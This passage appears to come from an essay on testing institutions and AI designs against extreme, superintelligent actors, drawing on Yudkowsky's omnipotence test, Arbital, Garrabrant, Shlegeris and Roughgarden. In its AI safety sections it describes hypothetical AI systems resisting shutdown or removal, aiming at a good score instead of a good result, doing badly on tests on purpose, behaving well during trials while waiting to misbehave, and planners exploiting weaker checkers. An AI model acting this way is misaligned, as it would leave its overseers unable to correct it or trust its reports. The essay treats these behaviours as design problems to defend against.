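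Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue more broadly that an intelligent system cannot know what it will decide before it has thought the matter through. A simple safety test would let it know in advance, so they conclude that no such test can exist. The weakness of this argument is that a safety test only has to rule out some decisions. Someone can be quite sure that they will not pick bleach for dinner before they know whether they will pick pasta or ratatouille.

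A test can be too lenient if the tester cannot list the actor's options. The tester might correctly predict that Russell's machine will make the oceans less acidic, and approve the plan because they cannot think of any harmful method it might use.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a superintelligence can do anything. Heninger (2023) examined the limits of prediction in pinball for the research group AI Impacts. Each time the ball hits a disk, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown to a couple of centimetres. Quantum physics prevents anyone from measuring the ball's starting state precisely enough to predict its path much further. No intelligence could therefore predict a lottery that used such a machine, although a superintelligence might still tamper with the machine or bribe its operator. A tester who gave the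 actor unlimited foresight would reject both this lottery and one whose numbers anybody could guess, and so could not tell which was better.

### When results can stand in for reasons

People often trust experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, because the experts have usually been right. The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. A patient can accept a doctor's instructions on this basis without understanding them, as long as there is some way to tell whether the doctor's patients get better.

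Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for a superintelligence, but sees two problems. The system may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it. It may also foresee how people will measure its performance and aim for a good score instead of a good result. People could look for a better measure, but only the system might be able to judge whether the new measure was better.

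Comparison is hardest for rare events. Suppose a system's task is to prevent pandemics, and that without it there would be a 3% chance of one each year. There would be a 74% chance of going ten years without a pandemic even if the system did nothing, so a decade without one would be little evidence that it works. Flood control is easier to judge. A country with 40 similar river basins could put the system in charge of 20, chosen at random, and compare the damage after ten years. Even this trial would reveal little about rare disasters. If the system's methods had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of wrecking any given basin it ran, there would be only about a 2% chance of seeing it happen in those ten years. A system waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave could also behave well throughout the trial.

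Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a similar argument for democracy in *Liberalism Forever*. Voters only need to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they could not have recognised the best policy in advance. Goldstein and Salib expect this ability to matter more in the far future, when policies will be more uncertain and bad rulers could last longer. They acknowledge that new problems, such as AI voters that can easily reproduce, could break the system without new institutions. The argument also depends on the government leaving when it loses and on its mistakes being reversible. A superintelligence might resist removal, and some of its mistakes could be permanent.

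Rost suggests limiting a superintelligence to areas where people can judge it by its results. Some of Rost's example mandates meet that standard much better than others. Verifying treaties is a good candidate, because when the system reports a hidden weapons factory, inspectors can go and look, even if they don't know how it found the factory. They would also have to search a random sample of the sites it declared clean, to find out what it misses or conceals. Watching for threats to human survival is a poor candidate, because people might not survive long enough to judge the system by its first missed warning.

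## What the cases share and when a failure at the extreme matters

The superintelligent official is the most extreme of the eight cases, and the evidence about it is among the weakest. The table compares all eight.

| Case | What the designer exaggerated | Kind of result | Assumption that carried it | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutions | Officials' selfishness | Prediction | Selfish officials struggle to combine | Exceptional ability, and the effect of distrust on honest officials |
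| Ciphers | An eavesdropper's computing power | Proof for the one-time pad, failed searches for most others | The key is random, secret and never reused | Altered messages, leaks and careless users |
| Voting and auctions | Participants' foresight and strategic skill | Proof | Each participant acts alone, under one name | Mistakes by poor strategists |
| Proof systems | An expert's computing power | Proof | The checker's questions are unpredictable, and the last step is easy to judge | Judges' biases |
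| Payments to forecasters | A forecaster's knowledge and influence | Proof | The forecaster cares only about the payment | Collusion and badly designed questions |
| Games and simulated economies | Skill gained through practice | Exploits and frequencies found by search | The simulated rules match the real ones | Moves missing from the simulation |
| Tax law | Patience and knowledge of the law | Exploits found by search | Courts will follow the wording | Loopholes the search missed |
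| Superintelligent official | Almost every ability useful in government | Prediction | People cannot judge its work for themselves | Actions nobody thought of |

The cases with proofs all limit the participant to a few kinds of message, such as a ballot, a bid or a probability. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can still only calculate, so nobody has to guess what it would do. An official that is better than people at everything has more options than anyone can list. Exaggerating one power without limit can therefore give a firmer result than exaggerating many powers a little.

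Hume's House of Commons, auctions of several items, competing forecasters and debates before a judge all become unsafe if the participants act together. Copies of one AI system may be able to do this without being especially intelligent, so a designer with time for only one extra test should probably check what happens when participants coordinate.

Most of the tests also assume that everyone else's behavior stays fixed while one strong actor looks for its best move. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that people, institutions and other AI systems will adapt to such an actor. They imagine three AI reservation systems that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end the evening with empty tables. Each system does its job well, so a test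 of any one of them that assumes nobody else adapts might find nothing wrong. The example is invented, but the paper also cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Adaptation can also protect a rule, since people whose habits are exploited have a reason to change them.

### A system that is safe only because it is weak

The most general argument for extreme tests comes from AI safety. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky asks developers to imagine that their AI system suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. The system passes if it would still do what its developers want, or would at least avoid catastrophe or fail safely. Yudkowsky counts a system that would do harm as having a bug, even if it never gains such powers, because its developers have written a program that would hurt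 them if it could, when they could have written a different one.

Yudkowsky compares this to a flaw in a rocket's software. Suppose NASA learned that an alignment of four planets would crash the software and make the rocket's engines explode. Even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, the engineers would conclude that the program handled some general case incorrectly and that the same error might have other triggers.

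The Boeing 787 had a similar problem. It could lose all its alternating-current power after being switched on for 248 days, because a software counter in its generator controls would overflow. A counter that ticks a hundred times a second takes about that long to pass 2^31, a common limit in software. Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing, according to HeraldNet's *FAA says software problem with Boeing 787s could be catastrophic*. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2015), first ordered airlines to switch the power off periodically, which enforced a limit that the design relied on. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), it instead required new software, which removed the need for that limit.

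Such limits can stop holding when a system becomes more powerful. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that the rocket's two inertial reference systems, which track its motion, had failed simultaneously. They were still running a calculation that only the older Ariane 4 had needed. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, which produced a number too large for the software to handle. The backup system did not help because it had the same flaw.

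The rocket comparison is less convincing for institutions, because closing a gap in a constitution can remove something valuable, while fixing a software fault usually leaves the rocket no worse at flying. The omnipotence test also concerns a system whose goals its developers can try to choose, whereas a cryptographer can't choose what an eavesdropper wants. Every cipher would fail against someone who knew every fact, including the key, but people don't consider that a flaw in the cipher.

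The closest equivalent in an institution is a rule that leaves participants nothing to gain by cheating. In a second-price auction, a self-interested bidder who acts alone and knows everything still does best by bidding what the item is worth to them. But a tax adviser who knew everything would use every loophole. The tax agency relies on the adviser's ignorance, so a more capable adviser is a greater threat to the agency than a more capable bidder is to the auctioneer.

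Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* draws a related distinction between three approaches to an AI system that unexpectedly gains internet access. Developers have directed the system if its goals lead it to use the internet well. They have limited it if it does nothing online because they have not yet approved that kind of activity. They oppose it if they expect it to misuse the internet and try to block the connection, which is the only approach that requires them to outwit it.

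Yudkowsky applies the same thinking to a system that might suddenly become more capable. Programmers might not have time to notice the change and press a pause button, so it would be safer if the system paused itself when it detected a new ability and waited for their approval. Likewise, a list of permitted plans is safer than a list of forbidden ones, which would allow any plan nobody had thought of.

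### The place of fallback precautions

Yudkowsky still wants developers to put obstacles in the system's way, but first they should design the system as if every obstacle will fail. Then they should assume that this design has failed and add obstacles that would stop a system with realistic powers. For example, they might put the computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Estimates of what the system can really do are useful at this second stage.

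Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* compares these obstacles to the concrete containment shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts, but they don't plan for the core to melt and the shell to contain it. By this standard, audits are worth adding to a tax law, but they don't justify leaving a known loophole open.

The first stage is extremely difficult. An AI system built to fetch coffee can't do so while switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from pressing its off switch. If developers give it a goal of obeying the switch, it may try to influence whether anyone presses it. If they give it a goal of shutting down when the switch is pressed, it may first build another system to fetch the coffee. Arbital describes the general problem as major and unsolved. Until someone solves it, developers of very capable systems will have to rely on precautions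 meant to be secondary.

### Unequal parts of one system

In the discussion on Arbital's copy of *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a commenter called Paul objected that many AI systems have several interacting parts, and that the world may contain many AI systems. Paul thought it would be "pretty ambitious" to make all this safe even if one part became omniscient and the others did not. Paul also did not expect large gaps in capability to open unnoticed by the AI systems that design new ones. On this view, whether to design for such gaps depends on how likely they are.

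Paul also anticipated the response that if a design fails when the gap is large enough, there is no good reason to trust that the real gap is small enough. Paul did not find this compelling when designers can say fairly precisely how small the gap must be for the design to be safe.

The reply was that a system should detect when one part gets too far ahead of another, then limit the stronger part or shut down safely. A third comment pointed out that Paul had said large gaps were unlikely, not that they were safe.

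The two positions are closer than they seem, because designers who can say how large a gap is safe can also set an alarm for when the gap exceeds that size. This should be much easier than making the system safe at every gap. Beanstalk's software could have suspended voting when one participant acquired two-thirds of the votes in a single transaction. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading after a sharp fall in prices.

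However, the alarm works only if the stronger part can't fake the measurement behind it. Votes in a public record are easy to count, but an AI system's planning ability is much harder to measure, especially if the system can recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Paul's objection is strongest where the gap is easy to measure, because the designers can then check whether it is growing.

### Stronger, weaker and unevenly matched actors

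Garrabrant, in *Robustness to Scale*, separates three questions that a single extreme test can blur together:

- Does the design still work if the AI system becomes more powerful?
- Does it fail gracefully if the system is less capable than the designers expected?
- Does it depend on different parts of the system being about equally capable?

For the first, Garrabrant suggests imagining that the system fully maximises whatever it is pursuing. In one common failure, developers expect the system to do a task in a particular way, but it finds a disastrous way they had not considered. In another, they add restrictions so that the best plan has a useful side effect, but a stronger system finds a way around the restrictions.

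The second question is whether a design still works when the actor is weaker than assumed. Garrabrant describes a system that predicts what people would approve of and does only that. It might be safe if its predictions were perfect, but a weaker system makes errors, and these can multiply if it relies on many simulated people at once. Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022) describes how its author recognized this problem late, having thought it less important than the other two. The same problem arises when an ordinary person bids in an auction that is safe for perfect strategists.

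The third question matters most when one part of a system checks another. If one part suggests plans and another looks for flaws, a planner much stronger than the checker can find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. Similarly, Boston's old school-choice rule harmed families who were worse at strategy.

One commenter was less worried about the last two questions because designers can often measure whether a part is capable enough, or how two parts compare. Another worried that a system trained to play both sides of an unequal game may improve faster at one side than the other. Garrabrant wanted more to clarify the choice than to settle it, and accepted that developers may have to use systems that fail some of these tests and be careful not to push them beyond their limits.

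An experiment on voting shows that the rules that best resist manipulation can differ with the manipulator's ability. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained over 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to cast dishonest ballots under eight voting rules. The simulated elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network had limited information, such as which candidate in each pair a majority preferred. For comparison, the researchers calculated the gains of an ideal manipulator who knew every ballot and always chose the best response.

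Even the networks could easily manipulate the Borda count. Instant runoff, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote, was much harder for them to manipulate, although the ideal manipulator did quite well against it. The ideal manipulator gained less under Minimax, a rule that elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. But in two of the three models of voters' preferences, networks that knew the majority preferences gained about as much under Minimax as under instant runoff, or slightly more.

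The type of information mattered too. A network that knew only who would win an honest election could make 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's profit under instant runoff, but under Minimax it made almost nothing and sometimes took a loss. As the number of candidates rose from three to six, the ideal manipulator's profit grew while the networks captured a smaller share of it, so the ideal manipulator became a worse guide to what the networks could do.

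Minimax was among the least manipulable rules overall, so a committee might choose it whichever kind of manipulator it feared. The results cover only one manipulator among honest voters. The networks were also simple, and better software would probably come closer to the ideal.

### Reasons to assume the worst

People may test rules against an extreme actor for quite different reasons. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) lists several and argues that people often confuse them.

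The most important reason a failure at the extreme matters for institutions is that somebody may be looking for the worst case. Suppose a tax law has 100 equally profitable loopholes and Congress closes 99. The risk that a taxpayer will stumble into one by accident falls by 99%, but an adviser who can find the remaining loophole has lost almost nothing. The loophole still matters even if it involves a bizarre series of transactions, because the adviser is searching for bizarre transactions that work. A critic who wants to dismiss it would have to show that nobody is searching, or that it is too hard to find.

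A bad outcome can also be likely without anyone seeking it. If most of the AI systems that a training method could produce are unsafe, the developers will probably get an unsafe one, but if half are safe, they have an even chance of getting a safe one. Shlegeris contrasts this with the situation where an unsafe system already exists. That system may search for ways past the developers' checks, so blocking only some of those ways achieves little. Shlegeris admits confusing the two situations until shortly before writing the article.

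In an institution, a participant can often create a rare condition on purpose, whereas the one in NASA's imaginary rocket example could arise only by chance, because nobody can arrange the planets. Few people would have expected a Beanstalk user to hold two-thirds of the votes for a few seconds, but the attacker stood to gain tens of millions of dollars by making it happen.

Other reasons don't require the worst case to be likely. A cryptographer assumes that someone reads every message because a method that works then will also work when nobody is listening. Many small risks can also add up to a large one. If a plan has 100 independent ways to fail, each with a 1% chance, it has about a 63% chance of failing in at least one of them. People also tend to be too optimistic about their plans, which is a reason to expect more trouble than they predict.

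Worst-case thinking can help people choose what to work on. Extra effort may change the result most in situations where success and failure are about equally likely. If so, someone who expects things to go well should work on scenarios that are worse than expected, and someone who expects disaster should work on ones that are better. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* noted that the choice also depends on how many people already work on each scenario and how easy progress is there.

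### When an extreme test gives bad advice

Computer scientists have long seen worst-case tests mislead. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, gives the example of the simplex method, which George Dantzig proposed in the 1940s. It solves problems such as finding the cheapest diet that meets nutritional requirements, and it routinely handles millions of variables. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which its running time grows exponentially. Somebody who judged only by the worst case would have picked the ellipsoid method, the first with a much better guarantee, but it is too slow in practice to compete.

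Voting rules are a harsher example. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a designer who insisted on a rule that even ideal strategists could not manipulate would have to replace a workable election among three or more candidates with a dictatorship or a lottery.

An extreme test can also be too hard for any design to pass. A computer's cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used pages of data. When it is full, the computer must remove one page to add another. Engineers prefer to remove the page unused for longest, because people tend to return to recent pages. Suppose the cache holds two pages and an adversary can request any of three. The adversary can make every request fail by always requesting the missing page. This works against any rule for removing pages that doesn't use chance.

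A rival that knew all future requests would fail at most half the time here, and at most one time in *k* with a cache of *k* pages. *Resource Augmentation* (2020) points out that comparing ordinary rules with this rival makes them seem to get worse as the cache grows, although in practice they get better. The comparison also scores the engineers' rule the same as one that removes whichever page arrived first, although the engineers' rule usually works better.

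Roughgarden describes solving this problem by limiting the adversary. In real use, a long run of requests usually involves only a few different pages. If designers specify a limit on the number of pages, they can prove more useful guarantees and compare the rules again. Roughgarden considers a fully adversarial model "rather paranoid" outside security applications. This fits Shlegeris's distinction, since computer users, unlike tax advisers who choose transactions to make the law fail, aren't trying to make the cache fail.

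Commenters on Shlegeris's article had a similar disagreement. One said that the worst case is often much easier to analyse than a realistic one. Another replied that even the best available result in the worst case is usually unacceptable, and expected most worst-case assumptions to make AI safety problems unsolvable. One compromise raised in the discussion is to judge a design by, for example, the worst 1% of cases, as engineers do when measuring website delays. For an institution, this makes sense only if nobody can choose which cases occur.

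It may also be too much to assume that even a superintelligence is omniscient, since the limits on predicting a pinball's path apply to the weather too. Heninger and Johnson point out in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that weather simulations are less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. A commenter objected that intelligence is also useful for steering events. An expert pinball player can't predict the ball's whole path but keeps it where they can control the next shot. A designer can safely assume that nobody will predict the weather a year ahead, but not that this will stop a capable actor from getting what it wants.

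Even when every design fails, the reasons for failure can be informative. Rost sorts the superintelligent official's failures by what might repair them. This helps researchers decide what to work on, but it doesn't help a government choose between two constitutions that both fail.

A tester can rank designs by increasing the actor's power in steps and recording where each design fails. Every cipher with a short key fails against unlimited computing power, but a 128-bit key withstands far faster computers than a 64-bit key does. AlphaZero's designers similarly varied thinking time. The tester can then compare each breaking point with the strongest actor likely to appear while the design is in use, leaving a wider margin where a failure would be permanent. Computing power and money are easy to measure, but nobody has a comparable scale for persuasion or strategic skill, so the breaking point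 of a constitution is much harder to find.
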